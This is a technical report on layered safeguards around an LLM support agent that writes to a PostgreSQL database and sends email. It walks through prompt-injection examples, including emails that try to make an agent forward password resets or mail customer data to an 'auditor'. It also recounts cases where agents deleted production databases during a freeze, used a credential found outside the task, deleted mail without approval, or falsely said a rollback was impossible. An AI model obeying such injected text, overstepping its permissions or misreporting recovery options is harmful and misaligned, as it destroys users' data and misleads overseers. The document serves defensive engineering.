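# Defence in depth for an LLM agent that can write to production databases and send email

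## What is a database-and-email agent, and what is defence in depth?

A database-and-email agent is a language model that can change a company's live records and send email without a person typing each command. Customer support is a typical use. Defence in depth means placing several different controls around something valuable or dangerous, so that one failure is not enough to cause serious harm. Reactor engineers borrowed the phrase from warfare, and computer-security specialists adopted it later.

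Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) notes that "agent" has no settled definition and offers a working one: a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. This report uses the term more narrowly to mean a language model working in a loop, in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again.

### The agent, its harness and its tools

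An online shop, for example, might have a support agent that reads incoming email and a PostgreSQL database. The database has four tables: customers, orders, refunds and support_notes. The support_notes table contains staff remarks about past cases, often with the customer's own words pasted in. The agent is allowed to change an order's status, issue refunds and send email. On a normal day it writes to the database about 40 times and sends about 200 emails.

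A customer writes that order 5127 never arrived and asks for a refund. Ordinary code assembles a prompt from the shop's instructions, a description of the tools and the customer's email, and passes it to the model. The model outputs a request to read order 5127 from the database. The code runs the request and adds the result to the prompt: the order was dispatched three weeks ago and has no delivery scan. The model then requests a second read, a search of the refunds table, which holds nothing for this order. Finally, it requests two writes, to create a refund and change the order's status, and an email to the customer, and the loop ends.

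The ordinary code is the harness. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* explains that in OpenAI's programming agent, the model reasons at each step, while the harness executes the commands, collects the outputs, manages permissions and ends the loop. The model produces only text, and nothing happens to the database until the harness acts on that text, so the harness is a natural place for a safety check. The harness also controls how fast the agent acts. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, so one bad run at the shop could exceed a normal day's 40 writes before anyone looked.

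A tool call is the structured request that the harness carries out. For the change of status it might contain this statement:

`UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded' WHERE order_id = 5127;`

Without the part that begins with WHERE, the same statement marks every order in the shop as refunded.

The database runs the statement only if the agent's database role permits it. A role is a named identity with a list of permitted operations, which the database enforces. The shop might create a role called support_agent that can read all four tables and update orders but can't delete anything. If the agent sends a DELETE statement under that role, the database returns an error, regardless of the model's reasoning. To log in under the role, the harness needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves an identity and carries its permissions. In this example, the credential is the password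 for support_agent. Anyone who copies that password gets the same permissions and can use them without the agent.

Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the model obeys as if it were an instruction from its user. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) gives the example of an email telling a person's AI assistant that its owner wants all password-reset messages forwarded to a certain address and then deleted from the inbox. This can work because the model receives instructions and correspondence as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments it processes) and cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. Willison coined the term after SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command.

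### Four sources of harm

The agent can cause harm by mistake, without an attacker. For example, it might omit the WHERE clause from a query, or refund the wrong one of two customers with the same name.

Prompt injection lets an outsider who has no account or password attack the agent by emailing the shop's support address. The shop cannot simply block mail from strangers, because the agent's job is to answer it.

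A stolen or misused credential lets someone use the database without going through the agent. For example, someone might find the support_agent password in an old configuration file and connect directly, or an engineer might borrow it for an unrelated job. The checks in the harness don't run on these connections, so only the database's own restrictions apply.

A user may also ask for something they aren't allowed to have. For example, a customer might ask for the delivery address on somebody else's order, or a shop employee might ask what a well-known customer has been buying. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a founding text of computer security, that the biggest complication in a shared system is that the intruder "may be an otherwise legitimate user".

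In a support inbox, an improper request and an injection can be hard to tell apart, since both arrive as email. They differ in whose authority the sender claims. A customer who demands a refund after the returns deadline is asking as a customer, and the agent fails if it pays. Someone who writes "the support manager has already approved this" is trying to get the model to treat a stranger's words as the shop's.

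The sources are worth separating because they call for different controls. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, match types of attacker with defences. Their defences against someone who controls content the agent will read include source allowlists, isolation of untrusted text and least privilege. Their defences against an insider include separation of duties, audit logs, approval workflows and access control. The two lists share no items, though least privilege and access control are closely related.

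### The lethal trifecta, and what write access adds

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into fetching the data and sending it out. The shop's agent has all three because its job is to read the customers table, read email from strangers, and send email.

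An attacker could send the shop a message that looks like a complaint but includes a paragraph telling the assistant to look up the fifty most recent customers and email their names and addresses to an "auditor". The model requests a read of the customers table, which its role permits, and then requests an email, which it does 200 times a day. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) treats this as a general property of attacks on agents, in which the harm comes from combining actions that are each authorised.

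Removing any one of the three abilities prevents the leak. An agent that reads hostile mail but no private data has nothing to leak, and one that cannot send anything out cannot pass on what it reads. Willison advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid combining all three. The shop would have to give up most of what it wanted from the agent to follow that advice, but it can narrow each ability. For instance, it can let the agent see only the record of the customer who wrote in, or send mail only to the address on that record.

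The trifecta describes data theft, but an agent with write access can also do damage without sending any data out. Saltzer and Schroeder separate three kinds of violation: unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and denial of use to people entitled to it. They note that an intruder can modify information without seeing what has changed. An injected instruction to mark all open orders as cancelled would hurt the shop badly even if the agent could not send email, and a false row in the refunds table costs the shop money. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang write that the same text can be harmless in a chatbot and dangerous in an agent with database write privileges.

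Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, which builds on Willison's idea, takes account of this by widening the last of the three abilities to "change state or communicate externally". Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of the three within one session until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The shop's agent breaks the rule because it has all three, and either its database writes or its email would be enough to count as the third.

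Text in the database may also be untrustworthy. Staff paste customers' words into support_notes, so a hostile sentence that arrived by email in March may reach the model from the shop's own records in June. If the shop screens incoming email but treats the database as safe, hostile text can still reach the model.

### Where defence in depth comes from

In the First World War, heavy artillery made it deadly to crowd troops into the front line. French and German commanders came to prefer a thinly held forward line with stronger positions behind it. German regulations of December 1916 no longer required troops to hold the front line at all costs. An attacker who broke through would advance beyond the support of his own guns and meet more resistance the further he went. The plan allowed for losing the first trench while the defenders wore the attack down.

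The idea reached nuclear engineering through the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), writes in the NRC's *Defense in Depth* that the engineers there spoke of "lines of defense": trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, and backup cooling and power. The backup shutdown system had its own backup, which would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives. The phrase "defense in depth" seems to have entered the nuclear field in 1958, also at Hanford. In a 1965 letter to Congress, Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors.

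Armies used defence in depth against an opponent, while reactor engineers used it chiefly to guard against broken equipment and human error. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the engineering version with a ship. Four reasonably reliable engines are less likely to all fail together than one excellent engine is to fail, and engines of different types are safer still.

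The fullest statement of the nuclear doctrine is the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), from the International Atomic Energy Agency. It sets out five levels:

1. prevent abnormal operation;
2. detect and control it if it occurs;
3. contain the accidents that the designers planned for;
4. limit the severe ones they did not;
5. protect the public once radiation has escaped.

Prevention takes priority because a plant already in trouble behaves less predictably. The shop has rough counterparts to the plant's defences, starting with a narrow database role and ending with warnings to customers about a leak.

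Two of the IAEA's conditions are easy to forget when borrowing the phrase. The first is that the levels should be independent. A fire can start an accident and also disable the equipment meant to cope with it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several layers at once. In the shop, the equivalent might be a single administrator password that opens the database, the backups and the log. The second is that having several defences does not justify running the plant with one of them missing. A manager who turns off refund approval because "we have backups anyway" breaks this condition.

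In computing, defence in depth is again directed at an opponent. The US National Security Agency's *Defense in Depth*, an undated strategy paper, assumes that even the best security products have weaknesses that an adversary will eventually find. It therefore recommends placing several mechanisms between the adversary and the target, each of which "must present unique obstacles" and should combine protection with detection. The paper also lists fire, flood and user error among the things to resist. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines the term in much the same way but cautions that, while an attacker has to cross trenches in order, it is hard to make certain that no path through a computer network goes around every layer. The shop's stolen password gives an attacker such a path around everything built into the harness.

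### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote when many people had begun to share one computer. Since nobody knew how to build such a system without flaws, they offered eight design principles to make the flaws fewer and less serious. The best known is least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that this limits accidental damage, since a program cannot ruin a record it has no access to. The principle also shortens investigations of misuse, because fewer programs have any given permission.

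The shop's agent never needs to delete customer records, so permission to delete them would bring no benefit and could be ruinous if something went wrong.

Agents make the principle harder to apply. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a conventional app has a fixed purpose from which its developer can work out the permissions it needs, whereas an agent's needs depend on a task that isn't known until someone states it. Answering the email about order 5127 requires access to one order, but the support_agent role has to cover every order because the next email could be about any of them. A fixed role therefore limits the damage an agent can do, but the limit is usually fairly high, which is a good reason to have other controls as well.

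Earlier forms of several of those controls appear in the same paper. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that access should rest on permission rather than exclusion, which favours an allowlist over a denylist. A mistake in an allowlist, which names what is permitted and refuses the rest, tends to block something legitimate, and people complain, whereas a mistake in a denylist, which names what is forbidden and permits the rest, lets something through, perhaps unnoticed. The policy check is based on their demand that the system check every access for authority, and human approval is based on their preference for locks that need two keys, held by different people. They were less enthusiastic about relying on records of a break-in, because a clever attacker can erase the traces. An audit log that the agent can alter has the same defect.

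### The layers around the shop's agent

A layer is a control that can prevent or limit harm even when the other controls have failed. Training the model to resist hostile instructions also helps, but Christodorescu and colleagues, drawing on the history of computer security, argue that hardening one component is rarely enough. The layers below all sit outside the model. Some of them matter most for irreversible actions, meaning those the shop has no means to undo, such as delivering an email.

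| Layer | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Database role: the operations the database permits to one identity | Deletion of customer records, even by someone with the stolen password | A wrong refund, if the role may issue refunds |
| Separate credentials: one for reading, another for writing | Changes to records by a thief who has only the reading password | Leaks of anything that password can read |
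| Email allowlist: permitted recipients, with all others refused | A customer list on its way to a stranger | One customer's data in a message to another permitted recipient |
| Policy check: fixed code that allows, refuses or holds each tool call | An UPDATE with no WHERE clause; a refund above the order's price | Cases its programmers did not foresee; a direct login that avoids the harness |
| Confirmation gate: the action waits until an authorised person approves it | A large refund that looks wrong to the approver | A harmful action that looks routine, or an approver who has stopped reading |
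| Rate limit: a cap on actions, rows or messages in a given time | Thousands of emails in an hour | One damaging email |
| Backup: an earlier copy of the database | Permanent loss of altered or deleted records | A leak, a delivered email, money already paid out |
| Audit log: a record of each action, its identity and its approver, beyond the agent's reach | Harm that would otherwise continue unnoticed, provided someone reads the log | The first harmful action |

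## Why is a well-behaved model not enough?

Three incidents between July 2025 and April 2026 suggest that a capable model with clear instructions can't replace most of the layers around the shop's agent, even though every layer costs money or slows the agent down. In each incident, a programming agent deleted a live database that nobody had asked it to delete. These agents had a different job from the shop's agent, but they were dangerous for the same reason: they had a route to production data and a working credential.

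### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a platform where a user describes an application and an agent writes and runs the code. The project was under a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing in the live system was to change, and the agent had been told not to proceed without human approval. According to Fortune (2025), the agent ran commands on the live database anyway and wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

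When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had panicked because some queries came back empty. That is poor evidence of the cause, since a model composes such an explanation afterwards from the conversation so far. It is clearer that the database was not enforcing the freeze, because the agent could still change production data during it. A read-only role would have enforced the freeze, and a separate development copy of the data would have given the agent a place to work where its mistakes did not affect production.

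The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback to an earlier saved state was impossible. The software blogger Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried Replit's rollback anyway and got the data back. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have given up on data that still existed.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering and keeps its students' homework, projects and scores in a database on AWS. He published an hour-by-hour account of losing that database in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

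On the evening of 26 February 2026 he was moving a different website to AWS with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The work went through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform keeps a list of what it has created, the state file, and its `destroy` command deletes everything on that list. The accident happened in five steps:

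1. Grigorev put the new site into the same Terraform setup as the course platform, to save perhaps $5–10 a month. The agent advised him to keep the two apart, and he overruled it.
2. At about 10 pm he started the deployment from a new computer. The state file was still on the old one, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build it again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run partway.
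3. He told the agent to work out which resources were duplicates and delete only those.
4. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder across and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder, and the old state file, which listed the whole course platform, replaced the current one.
5. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` as cleaner than deleting the duplicates individually. That sounded logical to Grigorev, and he let it run.

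By about 11 pm the database, the automated snapshots, the network and the servers were gone, along with two and a half years of coursework.

The agent was told to remove duplicates, and it did so using Grigorev's own AWS access, which covered production. Several layers of defence were missing: a boundary between the two projects, deletion protection on the database, and a backup that the same command couldn't reach. Human review didn't make up for these gaps. Grigorev read the proposal and found it reasonable, because `terraform destroy` looks the same whichever state file it uses.

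AWS support found a snapshot that didn't appear in Grigorev's console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev says the incident was his fault, and his agents no longer run Terraform commands. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he discusses why limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

### PocketOS, April 2026

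PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), the programming agent Cursor was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a version of the software kept for testing. Cursor was using Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model.

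*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a report by the founder, Crane, describes how an agent set out to fix a mismatched credential in staging by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage. The agent needed an API token (a credential that one program uses to give commands to another) and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete any volume, including the one with the production database. The agent sent a single `volumeDelete` request, and the database was gone nine seconds later.

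The agent's rules, as it repeated them afterwards, included bans on guessing and on running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git manages versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. Any engineer would see that the second ban should also cover this more harmful action, but the written rule didn't, and no safeguard outside the model prevented the deletion.

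Crane and Railway disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway stored them on the same volume as the data, so they were deleted too, and that his most recent recoverable copy was three months old. He added that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. He restored the old copy and spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while customers stood at their counters.

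Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the customer is "back up with all their data". It says the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that the company also held "disaster backups" at another site. Railway gave Live Science much the same statement by email.

The two accounts can both be right because they mostly describe different moments. Crane wrote before anyone knew whether recovery would work, and he was describing the copies he could reach. Railway wrote after the recovery had succeeded, though Crane's customers still had a ruined weekend.

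Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token carries full authority and nobody can narrow it. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that Railway's process didn't make it obvious which to choose. Neither disputes that a token made for domain names could delete a production database. A narrower token would have stopped the agent, and so would a delay on deletions, which Railway's dashboard already had but its API lacked. The data was restored from the copies at the other site.

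### Two later cases

A similar incident occurred on 28 July 2026 with a newer model, Claude Opus 5. The AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page records that an agent running the model emptied a developer's live database at Supabase, a database host. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure without supervision. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which works out how two versions of a database's structure differ.

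To do this, the tool may need a scratch database, called a shadow database. Will Madden of Prisma, which makes the tool, explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run, without asking. The agent had supplied the live database's address as the shadow database's, so the run dropped all 22 tables, and with them the site's users, reviews and nearly 130 catalogue entries. Most of the content was recovered from backups and other sources, and the developer had to rebuild the rest.

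Here the agent broke no rule, since it had permission to run commands and fix the schema. The command is also hard to recognise as dangerous. `diff` suggests a comparison, and a filter that searched for "drop" or "delete" would have let it through. A database role without permission to drop tables would have prevented the wipe, however the command was worded.

The other case may not involve an agent at all. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent with access to a production company's server had deleted the finished edit of a whole television season. In *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, Landymore (2026) reports that the broadcaster's programme director denied that an agent had acted independently, blamed human error, and said the big problem was that the backup didn't work. The producers must recut the season from raw footage,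 and the premiere has moved from November to next year. A working backup would have made the deletion a minor nuisance, whether a person or an agent caused it.

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) conclude that in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS incidents, the instructions didn't stop the agent, and a layer it couldn't reach saved the data. That is a fair reading of three cases, but they can't show how often agents fail this way, because nobody counts the sessions in which an agent ran `terraform destroy` on the right file.

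### When someone is trying to make it fail

None of these incidents had an attacker, but the shop's agent also has to withstand prompt injection.

Models have followed injected instructions at rates too high for a business to accept. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent built on a frontier model of the time obeyed the hidden instruction in about a quarter of cases. That figure is too old to be a guide to current models. Small open models remain vulnerable. In the controlled experiment by Kaya and colleagues, some followed instructions planted in a support note and deleted records.

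Even a very low rate needs careful reading, because an attacker can keep trying. If each hostile email succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* emails succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose the model obeys one hostile email in a thousand. The chance that it obeys at least one is about 10% after a hundred such emails and about 63% after a thousand. Someone who sends ten a day to the shop's inbox reaches a thousand in a little over three months, at almost no cost.

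The formula treats attempts as independent, which is a simplification. Repeating a failed message may achieve nothing, but an attacker who studies the replies and rewrites the message can do better than the formula predicts. Adaptive attackers, who design their messages around a particular defence, have defeated many published defences. A success rate from a fixed set of test messages is therefore only a rough guide to how the model would fare against a patient attacker. A useful test for the shop would let the attacker adapt, measure the success rate after many attempts as well as after one, and give the agent tools like the shop's.

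### Why a rule in a prompt is not an enforced rule

The obvious remedy is a firmer instruction. The shop could add "never delete customer records" to its prompt, in capitals if necessary.

An instruction in the system prompt would probably help, and the model would usually follow it. But the instruction works only if the model follows it, whereas a database role restricts what the agent can do regardless of what the model decides. Crane described system prompts as "advisory, not enforcing" after losing a database.

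Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files, in which developers write standing instructions for Claude Code. A program picked out lines containing words such as "must" and "never", and a language model classified 870 of them as security rules. Yan then checked whether Claude Code has a built-in control that could enforce each rule without extra programming.

No control was found for 84–96% of the rules, depending on how closely a control has to fit. The model's generous matching found a control for 16.6% of the rules. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 lines, and the estimate fell to 4.4% under the strictest standard.

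A permission rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that exact command. The built-in controls can't enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because they can recognise commands and file paths but can't inspect the content of a commit for a password. Other rules depend on a condition that the controls can't check. A control can block publication of a software package, or ask each time, but it can't tell whether the developer is making a release. Rules beginning with "never" were enforceable more often than rules with "must", but the ranges overlapped too much to identify an enforceable rule from its wording.

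Yan measured whether one product has a suitable control for each rule, and found none for 84–96% of them. A developer who writes one of those rules and does nothing more is relying on the model to follow it. The figure isn't the share of rules that agents break or that go unenforced, since one team may enforce an unmatched rule with its own script, while another may never switch on a control that would have matched. The search also caught only about two-thirds of the security rules in the files, and most of the projects were new and little known.

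An agent can also lose a rule while it is working. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so when a session grows long, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary, which is called compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a situation close to the shop's. The researchers gave an agent an inbox to review, tools to read and delete messages, and the instruction "don't act until I tell you to", so it was supposed only to suggest deletions. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the harness summarised it, and a scripted message told the agent to carry on but did not authorise any deletions.

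In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the instruction to get approval. Repeating the instruction after the summary reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13. Most of the failures therefore came from losing the instruction, but the agent sometimes disobeyed it even when it had just been repeated. The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model much less capable than today's best, so the exact numbers matter less than the increase from none to 30.

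The same researchers then planted instructions of this kind in long conversations and checked whether they survived. The summarising methods kept 17% of them on average, but results varied widely. Keeping only the five most recent turns preserved essentially none, while GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the kind of conversation. Two of the three kinds consisted of unrelated material stitched together, which probably makes a stray instruction easier to lose. But in real programming sessions whose constraints had been there from the start, no method kept more than 28.6%.

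A fairly simple repair is to extract the user's constraints separately and attach them after the summary, which preserved over 90% of them when Wang and colleagues tried it. Shorter sessions also help. If the shop's harness starts afresh with each email and puts the standing instructions back into the prompt, compaction should seldom matter. The danger is greater if the agent works through a whole day's inbox in one session and a manager types "no refunds over £100 until I've checked with the bank" at nine in the morning.

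Even a perfectly preserved rule works only if the model follows it. The shop can go through its prompt line by line and note which outside control would enforce each rule if the model did not. Some rules will have no such control, and for those the shop relies on the model alone.

### Safety as a property of the system

The people involved in these incidents blamed different things. Grigorev blamed himself, while Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Madden, who is promoting a new version of the tool involved, argues that such losses "aren't really agent failures" but failures of tools that make disaster easy. The disagreement is natural because, in most of these cases, changing any one of several parts would have prevented the loss.

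Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety depends on how a system's parts interact. Inspecting one valve can't show whether a chemical plant is safe. Parts can each work as designed and still cause an accident together. Her examples include the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief signal, as the engineers expected. The software most likely treated the signal as touchdown, as specified, and shut the engines off too high above the ground, a failure that more reliable legs or software that followed its specification more closely would not have prevented.

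The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied the idea to AI in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). They give the example of a phishing email, which tricks its reader into giving away a password. A model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, since the text may be identical. The danger comes from the page the email links to and the people who receive it.

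Applied to an agent with a database, the argument runs as follows:

1. The harm is an event outside the model, such as lost records or a disclosed address.
2. Whether a given tool call causes that harm depends on the permissions behind it, the data it reaches and the copies that exist elsewhere.
3. The model often can't see those facts when it chooses the call.
4. So a model that behaves sensibly on the information it has can still cause serious harm, and nobody can establish that an agent is safe by examining the model alone.

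The first two premises are hard to dispute, since the same command can be harmless or disastrous depending on what it acts on. `terraform destroy` would have tidied up some duplicates with one state file and wiped out a business's infrastructure with another. The shop's UPDATE statement without its WHERE clause does no damage on a test copy. On the live database, the damage takes an hour to fix if last night's backup works, and might ruin the company if it doesn't.

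The third premise is weaker than it looks. The agents couldn't see some of the facts. Crane himself didn't know what his token could do, and a token is a string of random characters that doesn't show its permissions. But the agents also failed to use facts that were available. The DataTalks.Club agent had unpacked the old state file itself and could have read the list of what it was about to destroy. The PocketOS agent could have checked whether the volume belonged to production, or asked. Abdelwahab attributes this to agents having no real sense of "blast radius", the amount of damage that one action can do. That is a shortcoming of the model as well as of the system, and a better model might not have it.

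Good behaviour by the model still isn't sufficient for safety. This doesn't mean the model makes no difference, though people who make this point sometimes talk as if it did.

### What a better model changes

Better models probably cause fewer accidents. Under identical conditions, the six small models that Kaya and colleagues tested permanently destroyed protected data in 3.0% to 16.8% of trials, a spread as wide as the one between different database engines. At DataTalks.Club, following the model's advice to keep the projects apart would have prevented the accident. But making a model larger may not make it much more careful. The same paper cites SABER, a test of programming agents in which every model took harmful actions at a rate above 54%, with little change between 9 billion and 397 billion parameters.

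Crane expected people to say he should have used a better model, and answered that he had been using the best one on sale. This is a limited rebuttal, because even a model with a very low failure rate will sometimes fail, and far better models have come out since. But a low failure rate is still a problem when a single failure can cause a large loss.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the shop's database writes is badly wrong. At 40 writes a day, that is about three bad writes every two years. If the agent's role lets it change only one order at a time, the shop corrects the order and apologises. If the role lets it empty the table and the backup fails, the first bad write may erase every order for good. A model with a tenth of the error rate would make a bad write only once every seven years or nearly so, which is a real gain, but each bad write could do just as much damage. If the shop then gives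 the agent ten times as much work, bad writes will be as frequent as before.

A stronger version of the reply is that fixed controls can't recognise some harms at all. Yan's unmatched rules include many examples, such as a ban on writing customers' locations into a log. A crude control could block all logging, but that would make the software impossible to maintain. The rule is useful only if something can tell a location from other text and decide whether it belongs in the log.

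Every day, the shop faces cases that fixed rules can't settle. A customer asks about a late parcel, and the agent replies to the right address, within its sending limit, with an accurate summary of the case that includes a neighbour's phone number copied from support_notes. Every identity is correct, and the shop allows every action. A pattern filter might catch the number, but it would also hold back the courier's number, which the customer needs. Another customer convincingly claims that a vase is broken when it isn't. A fixed rule can cap the refund at the price of the vase, but the model has to judge whether to believe the customer if the shop doesn't want a person to do it.

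## What should the agent's database account be allowed to do?

A database can limit the damage from an agent's wrong decision, even though it can't check facts such as whether a customer's vase is really broken. The limits apply to every statement run under the agent's account, whoever or whatever wrote it. Google Cloud's *Best practices for securing agent interactions with Model Context Protocol* calls an account with minimal permissions "the first and most critical layer of defense". It recommends also setting permissions in the database itself, so that someone who steals the agent's cloud credentials still can't, for example, drop a table.

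### Changing rows and changing tables

Every PostgreSQL table has an owner, normally the role that created it. At first, only the owner and superusers (administrators exempt from permission checks) can use the table. Any other role needs a privilege, which the owner gives with the GRANT command. Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of a chapter in the PostgreSQL 17 manual, lists the privileges. SELECT lets a role read rows, INSERT add them, UPDATE change their values and DELETE remove them. The owner can limit SELECT, INSERT and UPDATE to particular columns.

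CREATE is a privilege on a schema, a named compartment of the database that holds tables. The rights to ALTER a table, which changes its columns, and to DROP it, which removes the table and everything in it, come with ownership and can't be granted separately. Members of the owning role can inherit these rights. An agent therefore can't drop a table if its role owns nothing and belongs to no owning role.

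Giving the agent an existing login is an easy mistake. A web application often creates its own tables, so its login owns them, and an agent that uses that login can drop them all. The Prisma command that dropped 22 tables worked only because the agent's login had at least an owner's rights.

TRUNCATE empties a whole table in one step, like a fast DELETE, but it has a separate privilege. Only a table's owner could use it until that privilege became grantable, a change recorded in Lane (2008), *Create a separate grantable privilege for TRUNCATE*. A mailing-list thread, Hackorum's *Why does TRUNCATE require a special privilege?*, gives some reasons for the separation. TRUNCATE locks the whole table, and it doesn't set off the triggers (small programs attached to a table) that run when someone deletes a row. If the shop used such a trigger to archive deleted orders, a TRUNCATE would remove orders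 without archiving them. `GRANT ALL` includes TRUNCATE, so the shop should grant each privilege by name instead.

### A role for the support agent

Suppose the shop's four tables are in a schema called `shop`, and that customers and refunds include card and bank details the agent never needs. The role could look like this:

```sql
-- A login that owns nothing (set its password separately)
CREATE ROLE support_agent LOGIN;
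GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA shop TO support_agent;

-- Reading: only these columns, so no card or bank details
GRANT SELECT (customer_id, name, email, address)
    ON shop.customers TO support_agent;
GRANT SELECT (order_id, customer_id, item, price, status)
    ON shop.orders TO support_agent;
GRANT SELECT (order_id, customer_id, amount)
    ON shop.refunds TO support_agent;
GRANT SELECT (customer_id, note)
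    ON shop.support_notes TO support_agent;

-- Writing: one column of one table
GRANT UPDATE (status) ON shop.orders TO support_agent;

-- No INSERT, DELETE or TRUNCATE: the database refuses all three
```

The grant has to list the columns one by one. If you grant access to the whole customers table and then revoke it for the card column, the card details stay readable, because the table grant still covers every column, according to 2ndQuadrant's *GRANT*.

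Denying the account DELETE matters as much as denying it DROP. When Kaya and colleagues tested a PostgreSQL role that couldn't drop or truncate tables but could delete rows, the loss of original records hardly changed.

The role can't issue refunds yet because it can't add rows to the refunds table. Granting it a plain INSERT privilege would let the agent create a refund of any size, so a separate function, defined below, handles refunds.

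### One customer at a time

These grants still let the agent read the name and address of every customer. Row-level security narrows that. It attaches a condition to a table, and PostgreSQL shows or changes only the rows that meet it:

```sql
ALTER TABLE shop.orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

-- The agent sees and changes only the current customer's orders
CREATE POLICY one_customer ON shop.orders
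    TO support_agent
    USING (customer_id = shop.session_customer());
```

The other three tables need the same two statements. `session_customer()` is a small function the shop writes, which returns the number of the customer whose email the agent is answering. With all this in place, the database responds as follows:

| Statement from the agent | Result |
|---|---|
| `SELECT name, email FROM shop.customers` | One row, the current customer |
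| `SELECT * FROM shop.customers` | Permission denied, because `*` includes the card column |
| `UPDATE shop.orders SET status = 'refunded'` | Changes this customer's orders and nobody else's |
| `UPDATE shop.orders SET price = 0` | Permission denied |
| `DELETE FROM shop.orders WHERE order_id = 5127` | Permission denied |
| `DROP TABLE shop.orders` | Error: not the owner |

The third line is the earlier statement with the missing WHERE clause, a mistake that a staff member can now correct in a few minutes.

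PostgreSQL returns an error when the agent's account lacks a privilege, but a row policy hides rows silently. If the agent tries to update another customer's order, PostgreSQL reports success with zero rows changed, and the agent may well tell the customer that the order doesn't exist. The harness should report any write that changes zero rows to the model as a failure.

According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, superusers and roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute always bypass row policies. The table's owner does too, unless the owner has turned on `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY`. This is a second reason not to give the agent the application's login. If the harness connects as the owner, the policies have no effect and no error appears, so the failure is hard to notice. The shop should test the policies by logging in as `support_agent` and querying another customer's order.

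Some operations also bypass row policies, whoever runs them. These include TRUNCATE, which applies to the whole table, and uniqueness checks. If the agent could add customers to a table that requires unique email addresses, a rejected address would reveal that its owner is already a customer. Withholding INSERT prevents that leak.

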